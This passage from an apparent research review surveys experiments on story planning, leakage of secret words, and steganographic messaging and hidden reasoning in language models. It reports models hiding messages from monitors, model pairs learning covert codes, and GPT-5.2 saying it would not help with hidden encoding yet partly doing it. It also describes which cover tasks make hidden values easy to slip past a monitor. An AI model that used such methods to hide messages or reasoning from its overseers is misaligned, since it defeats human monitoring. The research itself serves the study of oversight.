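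Throughout each story, the researchers then pushed the activations of the model OLMo in the direction that predicted a social event. At the second-highest strength, the share of social events rose by 17 percentage points, and pushing the opposite way lowered it by 24. But good predictions from a probe evidently don't guarantee control over the plot. Gemma's activations gave the best predictions overall, yet strong pushes in either direction reduced its share of social events and often ruined the text.

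Even the OLMo result isn't evidence of a plan. Because the push continued at every token, it may have made each event more social as the model wrote it. A change at one point would show planning only if it altered both a later event and the sentences that prepare for it. Jung and colleagues say their experiment doesn't establish this.

In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) also disabled components associated with narrative in three older models, and the generated text became less like a story. These components affect whether a model tells a story, but this is not evidence that the model plans the story's events.

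Outside fiction, how far ahead a model plans seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that planning signals fade quickly when models produce text from a formal grammar, but last longer when they must find a path through a network. On the longer path problems, a model trained to predict several tokens at once reached 85% accuracy, compared with 60% for one trained to predict only the next token. An ordinary story is probably more like the grammar task, because a writer can recover from most poor sentences. A story with a long payload is more like finding a path, because an early mistake can block a later event.

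### What about newer models?

Most of these experiments used models that are small or old by now. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes an example from a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. In the paper's method, one copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. For a simple couplet, the descriptions show Opus planning ahead of time to end on "rabbit".

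This evidence again comes from reading the activations, and the announcement doesn't report how changing the plan would affect the line. Anthropic also warns that the descriptions can be wrong and sometimes include details that were never in the text. The method does allow causal tests. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that Anthropic changed what the model wrote by editing some descriptions, but doesn't specify whether this included the couplet.

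Newer models may plan more than Qwen-3 14B does. Planning usually improved with size within a family, although Llama-3.1-70B shows that size alone isn't enough. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that training could make a difference, because in ordinary next-token training the model always continues from the correct text and never has to continue from its own bad beginnings. Reinforcement learning, in which a model writes whole answers and gets a reward for good ones, may put more pressure on it to plan.

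### From a line of verse to a plot

A couplet is unusually easy to plan because the goal is a single word in a known place, only about eight tokens away. The loss of Marta's cello may be three hundred tokens away, and several earlier details have to fit it, such as the weather and where she stows the case. Claude 3.5 Haiku can write towards a goal over one line. In most of the open models, perhaps only a short phrase adapts to the goal.

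A model can look back at a payload in the prompt whenever it reaches a choice, much as Llama-3.1-70B looks back at the word it has to match. It needs backward planning only to keep the choice from seeming forced, as in the description of a bot as "helpful and green".

Part of the plan can also be in the text of the story. If the model mentions a falling barometer while Marta is still on the quay, every later forward pass has that sentence as input, so the storm no longer depends on a hidden plan. The model only has to plan far enough ahead to mention the barometer. With a few such sentences, it could prepare for a distant event in short steps.

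Planning may work less well when the model has to compare whole plots. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) argues that ordinary one-pass generation doesn't hold several complete plots at once and choose the best. The essay includes no direct test of this, and the benchmark it cites measures how well models understand novels, not how they write them. Claude did have two candidate endings active at once, but each was a single word. If the claim is right, a model could still track a hidden meaning from scene to scene, but it might miss conflicts between distant events.

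An experimenter could test for planning directly by changing a model's representation of the ending at the start of a story. If the model had a plan, the ending should change, and readers who saw only the earlier scenes should guess the new ending more often than the old one. None of these studies ran this test on a plot.

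## What do stories reveal when a model is told to keep a secret?

A single word in a prompt can shape a whole story, even if nobody asks the model to use it. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* includes a story that GPT-4o wrote about a child named Coral, who lives in Seaview, collects seashells and meets playful dolphins. When a user wanted a recipe for a blue pan, the same model suggested blueberry pancakes. This effect, called semantic leakage, doesn't depend on repeating words. When some of the study's prompts introduced a concept in Hebrew or Chinese and continued in English, the concept still leaked into the English completions at about the usual rate.

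A concept can change a model's guess about a person who is only near it in the story. In *Guilt by Association*, nine models had to guess the gender of someone who had walked past a place such as a flower shop. With stereotypically female concepts, the share of "female" answers rose from 14% to 35%. Across all concepts, walking past had 73% of the effect of going in and shopping. In the four models whose probabilities the researchers could read, the shift appeared in the scores for the next word, so it takes only one forward pass.

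None of these models had any reason to keep the concept out of the text. Holtzman and West's experiment gave them one.

### Fifteen secret words

Holtzman and West used five objects (such as "lighthouse"), five abstract ideas (such as "patience") and five neutral words (such as "invoice"). For each one, they told a model to write a short story without mentioning the word or hinting at it. The stories averaged about 450 words.

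A second model, usually another copy of the writer, then tried to detect the secret in two ways. In the pair test, it read two stories with different secrets and chose the one whose secret was a given word. In free guessing, it read one story and had up to 20 attempts to name the secret word.

No story contained the secret word, but five of the seven main models still scored between 64 and 79% on the pair test, where chance is 50%. In free guessing, the reader named the exact word in 14 of 30 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 13 of 30 with DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly below 50% on the pair test, and the reader named the exact word in only 1 of their 60 trials.

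In Opus's story for "lighthouse", an old man climbs a spiral staircase, as he has every evening for 37 years, and polishes a great lens. The reader guessed the word on its first attempt. This example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the small models that Hamilton and Mimno studied put a lighthouse in half of their stories even with no secret to keep. The violin story is better evidence. Such coincidences can't explain the overall result, since the free-guessing test produced only one false positive.

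The pair test's 420 comparisons per model reuse the same stories. Fifteen stories make 105 pairs, and testing each pair with both words and in both orders gives exactly 420. Each story therefore seems to appear in 56 comparisons, so one unusually revealing story can raise the score noticeably. The study's significance tests treat the comparisons as independent, so they overstate the certainty. The effect also recurs across models and word lists, which is more convincing. With 15 nouns drawn at random from a frequency list, the four most readable models still scored between 60 and 70%.

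Holtzman and West don't say whether the models could reason in writing before writing their stories. They reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. According to OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.4*, that model doesn't reason unless the user changes a setting. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.6 Migration Guide* also describes reasoning in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as something the user enables, so these three models probably wrote their stories in one go. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't, because users can't switch off its reasoning, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*.

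### Writing away from the secret

Under a stricter instruction, the models had to avoid any theme, image or word that someone could associate with the secret. With "patience" as the secret, Opus wrote about a man called Marcus who hurls a plate at the wall, drives at over ninety and smashes up a desk. The reader failed to guess the word in 20 attempts. Across all seven models, successful guesses fell from 45 in 210 trials to 2.

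In the pair test, however, accuracy fell well below chance (50%) in every model except DeepSeek, and in GPT-5.4 it fell to 8.8%. The reader looked for the story that seemed closer to "patience", but Marcus's story was further from it than almost any other. Anyone who knows that GPT-5.4 overcompensates like this can reverse the reader's answer and be right 91% of the time.

Knowing that a model avoids its secret isn't always enough to work out the secret. When Holtzman and West told the readers to look for conspicuous absences, accuracy rose from 25 to 60% for Opus and from 30 to 70% for Grok 4. For GPT-5.4 it rose from 8.8% to only 43%. The lower figure was much more useful, because a reader who is almost always wrong can be corrected by reversing its answers.

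Under the same strict instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including those whose secret words were "violin" and "copper". The story for "lighthouse" was set in a hospital waiting room. Only four or five stories had no lighthouse, so a reader who noticed that a story lacked one could raise the probability that its secret was "lighthouse" from 1 in 15 to 1 in 4 or 5.

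An absence reveals this much only if the missing thing is normally common. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told a small open model not to mention concepts such as knives or polar bears while describing a scene where they would fit. The model never mentioned them, but it had mentioned them only 10% of the time without the instruction, so a reader could learn very little from their absence.

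The effect of avoidance is clearer when the secret is a number. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight commercial models to keep a random number secret while answering harmless requests, such as a request for a list of random numbers. Most models tended to leave the secret number out. A small model trained on such answers could then identify every two-digit secret in the test for Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It did no better than chance on other numbers in the same prompt that the models had not been told to protect.

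Stronger instructions to keep the secret often made the stories reveal more. The trained reader got 5% of Opus's digits right when Opus had a one-line request to keep the number private, below the 10% expected by chance, and 64% when Opus had a long, formal confidentiality policy. These percentages come from only ten secrets. The wording made hardly any difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which leaked under every instruction. Opus wrote no reasoning in these runs, so it can avoid a number without working out how in writing.

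Holtzman and West suggest that a model can't ignore a secret because it has to attend to the word to avoid it. Ramnauth and Scassellati trained probes on a model's activations and found that a forbidden concept remained easy to detect, even when the prompt only described it. This fits Holtzman and West's explanation, but the correlation doesn't show that the model uses the information the probes detect to avoid the concept.

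Forbidding a concept might even make it stronger, just as people who try not to think of a white bear can end up thinking of it more. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) reports such a rebound immediately after the instruction, especially when a long or related text follows. Ramnauth and Scassellati found no consistent rebound. In their models, a forbidden concept was generally easier to detect than one that never came up, but harder to detect than one the prompt asked for.

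### From accuracy to bits

The formula for a noisy yes-or-no choice, $1 - H(p)$, turns the pair-test scores into a rough number of bits.

| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Bits | Told to avoid all associations | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 0.26 | 26.7% | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 0.24 | 25.0% | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 0.23 | 47.5% | 0.00 |
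| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 0.12 | 26.0% | 0.17 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 0.06 | 30.3% | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 0.01 | 21.0% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 0.02 | 8.8% | 0.57 |

For four of the seven models, trying to avoid the secret revealed more than the accidental hints did. GPT-5.4's avoidance carried about twice as much information as the most obvious hints in the table. DeepSeek was the only model that came close to neutral.

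The conversion assumes that both ways of matching the word to the stories are equally likely beforehand, that the reader makes mistakes equally often either way, and that whoever uses the answers knows whether to reverse them. It also measures what a reader learns from two stories together, which is at most one bit because the reader is choosing between two stories.

Averaging over words may also hide some of the information. Under the milder instruction, the reader matched GPT-5.4's stories correctly every time for "entropy" and never for "bracket". Someone who knew for which words to reverse the reader's choice would learn far more than 0.02 bits. But there was apparently only one story per word, so the results can't show whether GPT-5.4 would treat "bracket" the same way in its next story.

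Free guessing can reveal much more than one bit. Suppose the secret is one of 10,000 equally likely words, and a reader can always find it within 20 guesses. The story has then narrowed the possibilities from 10,000 to 20, which takes

$$\log_2\frac{10{,}000}{20} \approx 9 \text{ bits}$$

Opus's stories revealed the secret in only 14 of 30 trials. If that rate held for all 10,000 words, the stories would reveal an average of at least about 3 bits each, by a standard bound called Fano's inequality.

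The stories may reveal even less than 3 bits, because the secrets were not random words from a list of 10,000. When Holtzman and West asked the models to suggest words for the experiment, at least three of them chose "telescope", "freedom" and "nostalgia", which were already among the 15 secrets. A reader inclined to guess such words needs less information from the story. One that knew all 15 secrets could have found the right one within 20 guesses without reading the story.

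### The same joke for eleven secrets

Short jokes revealed nothing about the secret in the pair test, where the five models that wrote them scored between 46 and 55%. For 11 of the 15 secrets, Opus told the same joke about scientists who don't trust atoms because they make up everything. For the other four, it told a joke about a library. Opus's jokes hardly varied, so the secrets could have little influence on them.

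The jokes may still carry some information. When there was no secret, Opus told the library joke all 15 times, so a reader who knew this could tell from the atoms joke that the prompt was different. The change of joke may have nothing to do with secrecy, because the prompt without a secret differed in another way: it described the model as a creative writer. If the same four secrets always produced the library joke, the choice of joke would also carry 0.84 bits about the word, but one joke per word is too few to rule out chance. A reader who looks only for themes would miss such a pattern, because nothing about a library suggests "cactus".

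Length alone doesn't explain the difference between jokes and stories. With Sonnet and DeepSeek, jokes with a setup of three or four paragraphs leaked about as much as stories, but with Llama and Opus they leaked less. Five-paragraph essays were nearly as long as the stories, but only Llama's leaked clearly, mostly through the choice of topic, such as live music when the secret was "violin". Once the model has settled on a topic, an essay leaves fewer open choices than a story, which keeps needing new places, people and events.

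### Larger writers or better readers?

Leakage appeared to rise sharply with model size. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed none, while one with 70 billion scored 84%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the score was 59% at 4 billion parameters and 83 to 84% at 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models attend better to the prompt and write more varied texts, so a secret has more chances to influence a choice.

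However, the writer and the reader were normally the same model. If that was also true here, the small models may have leaked their secrets but been unable to detect the leaks when reading. The choice of reader does make a difference, since Opus matched 87% of DeepSeek's stories correctly and DeepSeek matched 78%.

Other experiments also found leakage in small models. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* used separate programs to measure similarity, and on one of its measures the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model scored 78% and the 70-billion-parameter one scored 76%. The texts it tested were mostly short completions, written with no instruction to keep a secret. Ramnauth and Scassellati did forbid the concept, and they used Llama 3.1 8B, the same size and generation as the model that showed no leakage in the pair test. Its texts moved towards the forbidden concept by 0.012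 on a similarity scale. A reader that sees only two stories could easily miss such a small shift.

Size probably still affects the writing. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) started from the hypothesis that small models may not learn the associations that cause leakage, and Holtzman and West cite it as finding that larger models leak more. Having Opus read the small models' stories would help show how much of the jump comes from the writer.

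### A theme without a code

Opus and DeepSeek could usually match other models' stories to their secrets without an agreed code, because a violin suggests strings, a bow and warm wood to almost any capable reader. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose stories both models matched at or below chance. A habit of avoiding the secret isn't private either, since a monitor with access to the model can assign it secrets, read the resulting stories and learn which way it errs.

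The leakage by itself therefore doesn't hide anything from an ordinary reader. Holtzman and West didn't formally test this with people, but they say they could informally tell which stories had a secret. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, two people who didn't know the study's purpose judged which completions were closer to the concept. They largely agreed with each other, and their judgments also showed leakage.

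Holtzman and West chose the secret and told the models not to reveal it. Someone sending a hidden message would want to choose it and put several facts into one story. Holtzman and West came closest to testing two ideas at once in a decoy condition, where they gave the model a secret word, told it to focus on a second word instead, and forbade it to mention either.

With Llama 4, the decoy reduced readers' accuracy on the real secret from 79% to 51%, and readers could match the decoy itself 71% of the time. By the same conversion as before, the two words together carried about 0.13 bits, half of what the secret had carried alone. With Opus and DeepSeek, accuracy on the secret fell by 16 to 19 percentage points, but readers could still detect it, and they could detect the decoy too. The decoy drew leakage away from the secret in all of the five models tested except Sonnet.

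In free guessing, readers named the secret in 12 of 75 decoy trials and the decoy in 9, but never both in one trial. Holtzman and West conclude that a story leans towards one concept at a time. The numbers are too small to show that, because if the two kinds of success were independent, we would expect only one or two overlaps, and none about one time in five. The accuracy scores are better evidence that the two words compete. This model was trying to include neither word, so one that tried to include both might do better.

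More specific facts can also leak into a story. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) describes a role-played character who knows no Spanish. Two mechanics nearby mention, in Spanish, a mirror hidden in the warehouse. When asked about their conversation, the character brings up both the mirror and the warehouse. In a second version with a different object and place, the answer changes to match. The leak is nearly as large when the model writes the character's line as the scene's author instead of playing the character. Both facts leak together, but the character states them openly.

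A message without an obvious theme is harder to convey this way. The randomly chosen nouns, with fewer distinctive associations than "violin", leaked less than the original list. In Fairoze and colleagues' experiment, even a reader trained on that model's texts could not detect two-digit secrets in creative paragraphs or conversation. But in a separate test with requests from real users, a program that compared the overall meaning and style of Opus's answers identified one-digit secrets 61% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, even after the researchers had removed every digit from the answers.

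## How well can models hide a message or a calculation when told to?

Holtzman and West told their models to keep a secret out of a story. Other researchers have told models to hide information in a text, which tests more directly how much it can carry. Current models can often hide a short message (steganographic messaging), but they can rarely carry out a hidden calculation (steganographic reasoning).

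Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues (2025), in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, tested whether leading models could hide messages and calculations in text. Under ordinary conditions, the models couldn't hide even a short message without a monitor noticing. They could with extra help, such as a scratchpad the monitor didn't read and an agreement on how to encode the message.

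A scratchpad lets the sender compose and check the text in private, while an agreement settles what the sender has to write and how the receiver should read it. A model that succeeds with both might have needed only the agreement, so this result doesn't show that a model writing in one go, without a scratchpad, would fail.

### From eight digits to fifty

Karpov tested whether models could hide a message using an agreed scheme and no notes, running more than 10,000 trials on 34 models from six families. Each prompt contained an everyday question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast, a sequence of numbers to hide in the answer, and a table for converting digits into spelling. Karpov shuffled the table between trials so the models couldn't rely on a memorized code.

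Claude Opus 4.5 did best. With four digits to hide, it got 92% of the numbers right, and the whole sequence in 54% of trials. By chance, a text would contain the right digit in a given place only about 6% of the time. Longer sequences were much harder:

| Digits to hide | Numbers Opus 4.5 hid correctly |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 92% |
| 8 | 79% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 16 | 29% |
| 26 | 19% |
| 50 | 12% |

From 16 digits on, it never got a whole sequence right.

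Something besides length probably contributed to this decline. The sequences were regular, such as 12, 15, 18, 21, and some consisted of single digits. When Karpov looked only at the single-digit sequences, Opus 4.5 got every eight-digit one completely right. A rising sequence of single digits can't have more than ten terms, so the longer tests presumably used only numbers with two or three digits. To hide 12, 15, 18, 21, the model has to keep track, without notes, that the sixth sentence must hide the second digit of the third number. Its errors may have come more often from losing its place than from failing to find a suitable sentence.

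Another of Karpov's results suggests that counting is a problem. A scheme that used every word of the text worked for most models, but one that used every second word worked only for GPT-5.4, even though it constrains the text less.

A story code can avoid some of this difficulty. If one bit determines the weather during Marta's crossing, the model can use that bit when it writes the crossing, without having to count anything.

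The perfect score on eight single digits is hard to convert into bits. Only three rising sequences of that kind exist, starting at 0, 1 and 2, so the choice of sequence carries at most 1.6 bits. But the table changed from trial to trial, so the model had to meet eight conditions on its wording. Eight arbitrary digits would carry 26.6 bits, and a model that can look each one up in the prompt would probably hide them about as well as a rising sequence.

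The answers also looked innocent. Karpov had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each answer together with the everyday question, without any hint about the scheme. It caught only about one in a hundred of Opus 4.5's answers with single digits. Karpov's models had no scratchpad, like the models that Zolkowski and colleagues tested under ordinary conditions, but they did have an agreed scheme. The two studies used different models, messages and monitors, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model can hide a short message in its wording without a scratchpad if it knows the scheme.

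### Better models and more refusals

Models have become better at hiding messages over time. *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues, 2025) reported that commercial models prompted to hide 24-bit messages reached up to 65% accuracy. Open models that the team trained for the purpose reached up to 60%, but with messages of only 4 bits. In Karpov's later test, the average score across all lengths rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 45% for Opus 4.1 and 55% for Opus 4.5. Among the small Claude Haiku models, it rose from 9% for version 3 to 20% for version 4.5.

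Newer models don't always score higher, because some of them refuse, so a low score may not mean that a model is unable to hide a message. GPT-4.1 averaged 31%, more than the GPT-5 models, which refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in a preliminary test, and Karpov left it out of the experiments on hidden calculation. In 6 of 644 trials, GPT-5.2 said it couldn't help with hidden encoding and then encoded part of the sequence anyway.

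Models can also develop a scheme without being given one. In *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol models learned over 60 rounds to communicate which of four secrets was true through the wording of ordinary reports. They did so with 98.8% accuracy, although a monitor checked every message. Identifying one of four equally likely secrets takes two bits per report.

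### Calculating under cover

A hidden calculation is useful only if it lets the model solve problems that it can't solve without written reasoning. Karpov therefore chose problems separately for each model, using multi-step arithmetic, long additions, equations and mazes. Karpov adjusted the difficulty until the model solved about 90% of the problems with a chain of thought and about 30% without one. The final test used only problems that the model had solved with a chain of thought but not without one.

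The model then had to answer an everyday question while hiding its work on the problem in the spelling of the answer. A trial counted as a success if the hidden answer was correct and the monitor detected nothing. The model also had to fail the same problem both when it answered immediately and when it wrote 400 full stops first. Without these two checks, a model could pass by solving the problem silently.

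Karpov tested 18 combinations of model and problem type, with 50 trials each. The success rate never exceeded 11%, and it was zero in most combinations. With an ordinary chain of thought, the models solved at least 92% of the problems in 17 of the 18 combinations.

These rates are low partly because the definition is strict. A simpler comparison counts the problems a model solved with only one of the two methods, hidden reasoning or full stops.

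| Model | Solved only with hidden reasoning | Solved only with full stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11 | 14 |

No model did better when hiding its reasoning than when writing meaningless dots, and the Claude models did far better with the dots. Removing the conversion table from the prompt didn't change this, so the models weren't failing just because the table distracted them.

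Some models ignored the instruction and reasoned openly, some refused, and some produced text that looked as if it contained a code but decoded to nonsense. In general, the monitor caught the models that solved the hidden problems and missed only those that hadn't worked on them. The scheme probably also made the task harder, because each sentence could store only one digit, so an intermediate result such as 347 would take three sentences.

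### A few correct steps, then guesses

In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) tried to find out which part of the task is difficult. They had models hide either given values or the steps of a calculation in an ordinary answer. For comparison, they also tested encoded reasoning, in which the model wrote out a calculation in an unfamiliar vocabulary without disguising it as ordinary text. They switched off the models' chains of thought, so the models had to do all of this in one go.

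The calculations were simple but had many steps. In one, a switch starts in the off position, and each instruction either flips it or leaves it alone. In another, a ball lies under one of five cups, and the model has to track it as the cups move. These moves combine the same way as the sixty rotations in He and colleagues' experiment, so a model can't follow a long series of them silently.

Schulz and colleagues first tried prompting alone. They either gave eight leading models a formatting-based scheme with two worked examples or let the models invent a scheme. A separate model, GPT-5-mini, then rated each text's suspiciousness from 1 to 10, based only on whether anything seemed out of place. It was not given the schemes.

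Several models were good at hiding values they were given. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, got 87% of them right with an average suspiciousness of 1.2. But when the models had to calculate the values themselves, hardly any combination of model and scheme was both accurate and inconspicuous.

In messaging, accuracy was close to 100% at every position in the sequence, but in steganographic reasoning the first few values were right and the rest were no better than guesses. If a model had read back each hidden value to compute the next, it would have needed only one step each time, so the ninth step would have been no harder than the second. The errors suggest that the models instead worked out a few steps silently, hid the results as they would any other message, and guessed when they could no longer keep up.

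If the hidden values were helping, the models' final answers should also have been better than those they gave without writing anything. In the cup task, no model's answers were better. GPT-5.5 did improve when it could write its working openly in the unfamiliar vocabulary, so it could use that vocabulary to work out an answer. But it couldn't do this while also writing an ordinary answer, even after five worked examples.

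### An early sign that didn't hold up

Zolkowski and colleagues had earlier found more encouraging results when they asked GPT-4.5 to track something with two possible states through 3 to 12 changes while answering an unrelated question. It gave the right final state 72.1% of the time without any encoding, and 75.6% and 75.5% of the time with two subtle encoding schemes. They took this as an early sign of encoded reasoning, but also found that models could rarely hide their reasoning from a monitor.

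GPT-4.5 is no longer available, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven models of similar ability. The instructions for the encoding schemes also explained the tracking task more fully than the prompt without encoding did. When they added this explanation to the prompt without encoding, six of the seven models improved by 3.6 to 8.3 percentage points on that prompt. Against this fairer baseline, one of the schemes no longer helped any model.

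The other scheme still helped two models in a larger test, where Qwen3-235B gained 5.3 points and GPT-5-nano gained 3.7. But decoding their texts gave results no better than chance, so the hidden states weren't there. Qwen also wrote roughly 4.5 sentences that could carry a hidden state, whether it had to track 3 changes or 12.

The extra text alone doesn't explain the gain either. With 12 changes, Qwen was right 58% of the time when it had the encoding instructions. When it wrote a normal answer before giving the state, it was right 49% of the time, about the same as the baseline. Schulz and colleagues suspect that trying to encode the states leads the model to go through the changes one by one, even though it doesn't record them, but they haven't tested this.

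A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model uses hidden content to reason. An experimenter also has to check that the text contains the hidden values and that the model uses them.

### What training can add

Prompting may fail to bring out an ability a model could learn, so Schulz and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning. They rewarded an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for each hidden value it got right, and reduced the reward when the monitor flagged its text as suspicious. The calculation was the switch with five instructions.

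The model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about a hundred training steps. In steganographic reasoning, its accuracy was still 69% after 760 steps, compared with 50% for guessing. This plateau closely matches the earlier pattern, because a model that gets two values right and guesses the other three averages 70%. The measured accuracy was perfect for the first value and near chance from the third onward.

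Letting the model design its own scheme didn't help. With ten instructions, it reached 98% in encoded reasoning and 99% in messaging, but stayed between 54 and 59% in steganographic reasoning. Getting one value right and guessing the other nine would give 55%.

Reinforcement learning can reward a behaviour only after the model happens to produce it. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because the model learns from examples that already have the correct values hidden in them. Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned six models and counted the training steps each needed to reach 95% accuracy. The calculation was either the cup task or a running total in which only the remainder after division by three matters.

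| Model | Running total: messaging | Running total: reasoning | Cups: messaging | Cups: reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | not within 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not within 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not within 21,000 | 1,900 | not within 19,000 |
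| Inkling | 1,000 | not within 2,000 | not tested | not tested |

When models learned steganographic reasoning, they needed 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as they did to learn messaging. The largest model, Inkling (975 billion parameters), still performed close to chance when its training ended, so size alone doesn't seem to be enough.

The runs that failed might have succeeded with more training. For the first 4,300 steps, Qwen didn't produce a single completely correct running total, and at about 9,500 steps, fewer than one in ten were completely correct. Within about 900 more steps, more than 90% were. Someone who stopped training at step 9,000 would have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task.

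Schulz and colleagues suggest that steganographic reasoning is difficult because the model has to do so much in one forward pass. In messaging, it looks up a value and fits it into the answer. In encoded reasoning, it reads its last value, takes the next step and writes the result, but doesn't have to write about anything else. Steganographic reasoning requires all of this at once. This explanation fits the results, because the models learned both components easily and struggled only with the combination, but none of the experiments tested it directly.

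### A cover task full of arbitrary choices

The models did much better when the cover task was a packing puzzle, in which the model lists many random attempts to fill a bag with items that differ in weight and worth, then picks the best one. Which attempts it lists matters little, so they can carry hidden values without making the answer look odd.

Given a switch and 24 instructions, GPT-5.5 hid the switch's correct position after every step. Its final answer was right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without writing anything and 50% for guessing. None of the other eight models managed this. They included Claude Sonnet 5, which Schulz and colleagues could test because this task didn't trigger the refusals they got from Claude models elsewhere.

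With nine instructions, reinforcement learning also brought Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to 100% within about twenty steps. Schulz and colleagues then made the test more realistic by rewarding only the final answer. The same model stayed at chance, but the larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% by step 30. It also hid every intermediate position correctly, without being rewarded for it. The prompt still described the scheme, so the model didn't have to invent one. Its texts were fairly conspicuous, with an average suspiciousness of 5.2.

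To test whether the trained models used their hidden values, the researchers replaced one value with a wrong one and let the model continue. If the model reads that value back, the error should spread to later values. In the two models trained on the packing puzzle, 84% and 71% of the later values reflected the error.

The Qwen model that had learned the running total behaved differently depending on where the error was. When the first value was wrong, only 2.5% of the later values followed it, but when the error was in the fifth value or later, 80 to 95% did. The model could apparently still recalculate a short total silently, and relied on the hidden values only when the total became too long. It could manage three or four steps silently, about as far as the unsuccessful models got before they began to guess.

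GPT-5.5 wasn't part of this test, so the evidence that it used its hidden values is the gap between 92% and 46%. That gap is hard to explain otherwise, because the model did no better than chance when it had to track the switch silently.

Schulz and colleagues say the packing puzzle was easier because the model has no other work to do in the places where it hides values. It doesn't have to decide which attempt would be sensible, so it can use the forward pass there for the hidden calculation. They warn that the records of AI agents at work contain many similar choices, such as the names of variables in a program.

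A story has some choices of this kind. It hardly matters, at least at the beginning, whether Marta carries a cello or a clock. But a cello in the first scene affects what can happen in the fifth, whereas the attempts in the packing puzzle are independent of one another. A story also has fewer such choices. Recording 24 positions of a switch takes 24 bits, and the ten plot choices in the earlier example provide only 13.6, so the model would have to use smaller details too.

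All of these figures could overstate or understate what models can do. Schulz and colleagues explicitly asked for the behaviour and kept the calculations simple, which makes success more likely than in ordinary use. But they could only prompt the leading commercial models, not train them. GPT-5.5 succeeded at the packing puzzle with prompting alone, so a similar model might learn harder forms of hidden reasoning with training.

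### From words to plots

Nearly all of these schemes hide information in spelling, formatting or individual words. *StegoBench* (2026) compares how well models can be trained to use 18 schemes from the wider literature. Fine-tuning succeeded when the encoding depended on local choices of tokens. In two schemes based on word choice, the models got 0.7 to 3.2% and 0.2 to 1.7% of the hidden bits wrong. Even at an error rate of 3.2%, each hidden bit still carries about 0.8 bits of information. Schemes that required control over the text's structure or overall statistics were far less reliable, and several that generated the whole text collapsed during training. On the schemes that worked, small and medium-sized models often did as well as larger ones.

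This result doesn't transfer directly to plot codes, because the structural schemes in this literature concern how a text is arranged, not what happens in it. It may still be a bad sign for plot codes, since a plot, like a text's arrangement, is larger than a single word.

Either surface schemes or plot codes could be harder for a model. To hide digits in its spelling, a model has to write the text and encode the digits with the same words, though the two tasks are unrelated. When it hides a bit in the setting, the tasks largely coincide, because writing a story set in a desert also encodes the bit. However, the model has to keep the whole story consistent with the desert, while an odd spelling or a bold word doesn't affect the next paragraph.

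In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) had models hide roughly 4.4 to 6.4 bits per text in the kinds of reasoning step that a solution contains, rather than in its wording. But the models did this by rewriting a finished draft, which a model writing in one go can't do.

No published experiment seems to have asked a model to hide a chosen message in a plot while the model's reasoning was switched off. The closest is a game in *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026), which studies whether models can communicate through subtext. One model plays an author in a country with strict censorship and has up to ten chances to write about a banned topic, such as democracy. It succeeds if a critic recognizes the topic but an inquisitor mistakes the text for praise of something the state approves. If both recognize the banned topic, the author gets a strike, and the game ends after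 three strikes.

Gemini 2.5 Pro serves as both the critic and the inquisitor. The critic can read all of the author's earlier texts, while the inquisitor has only a profile of the author and a record of its own earlier verdicts. An author could therefore build up a hidden meaning over several texts that each look harmless.

| Author | Successful texts out of ten | Strikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2.20 | 0.85 |
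| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.30 | 2.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 2.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing only approved texts | 0.40 | 0.30 |

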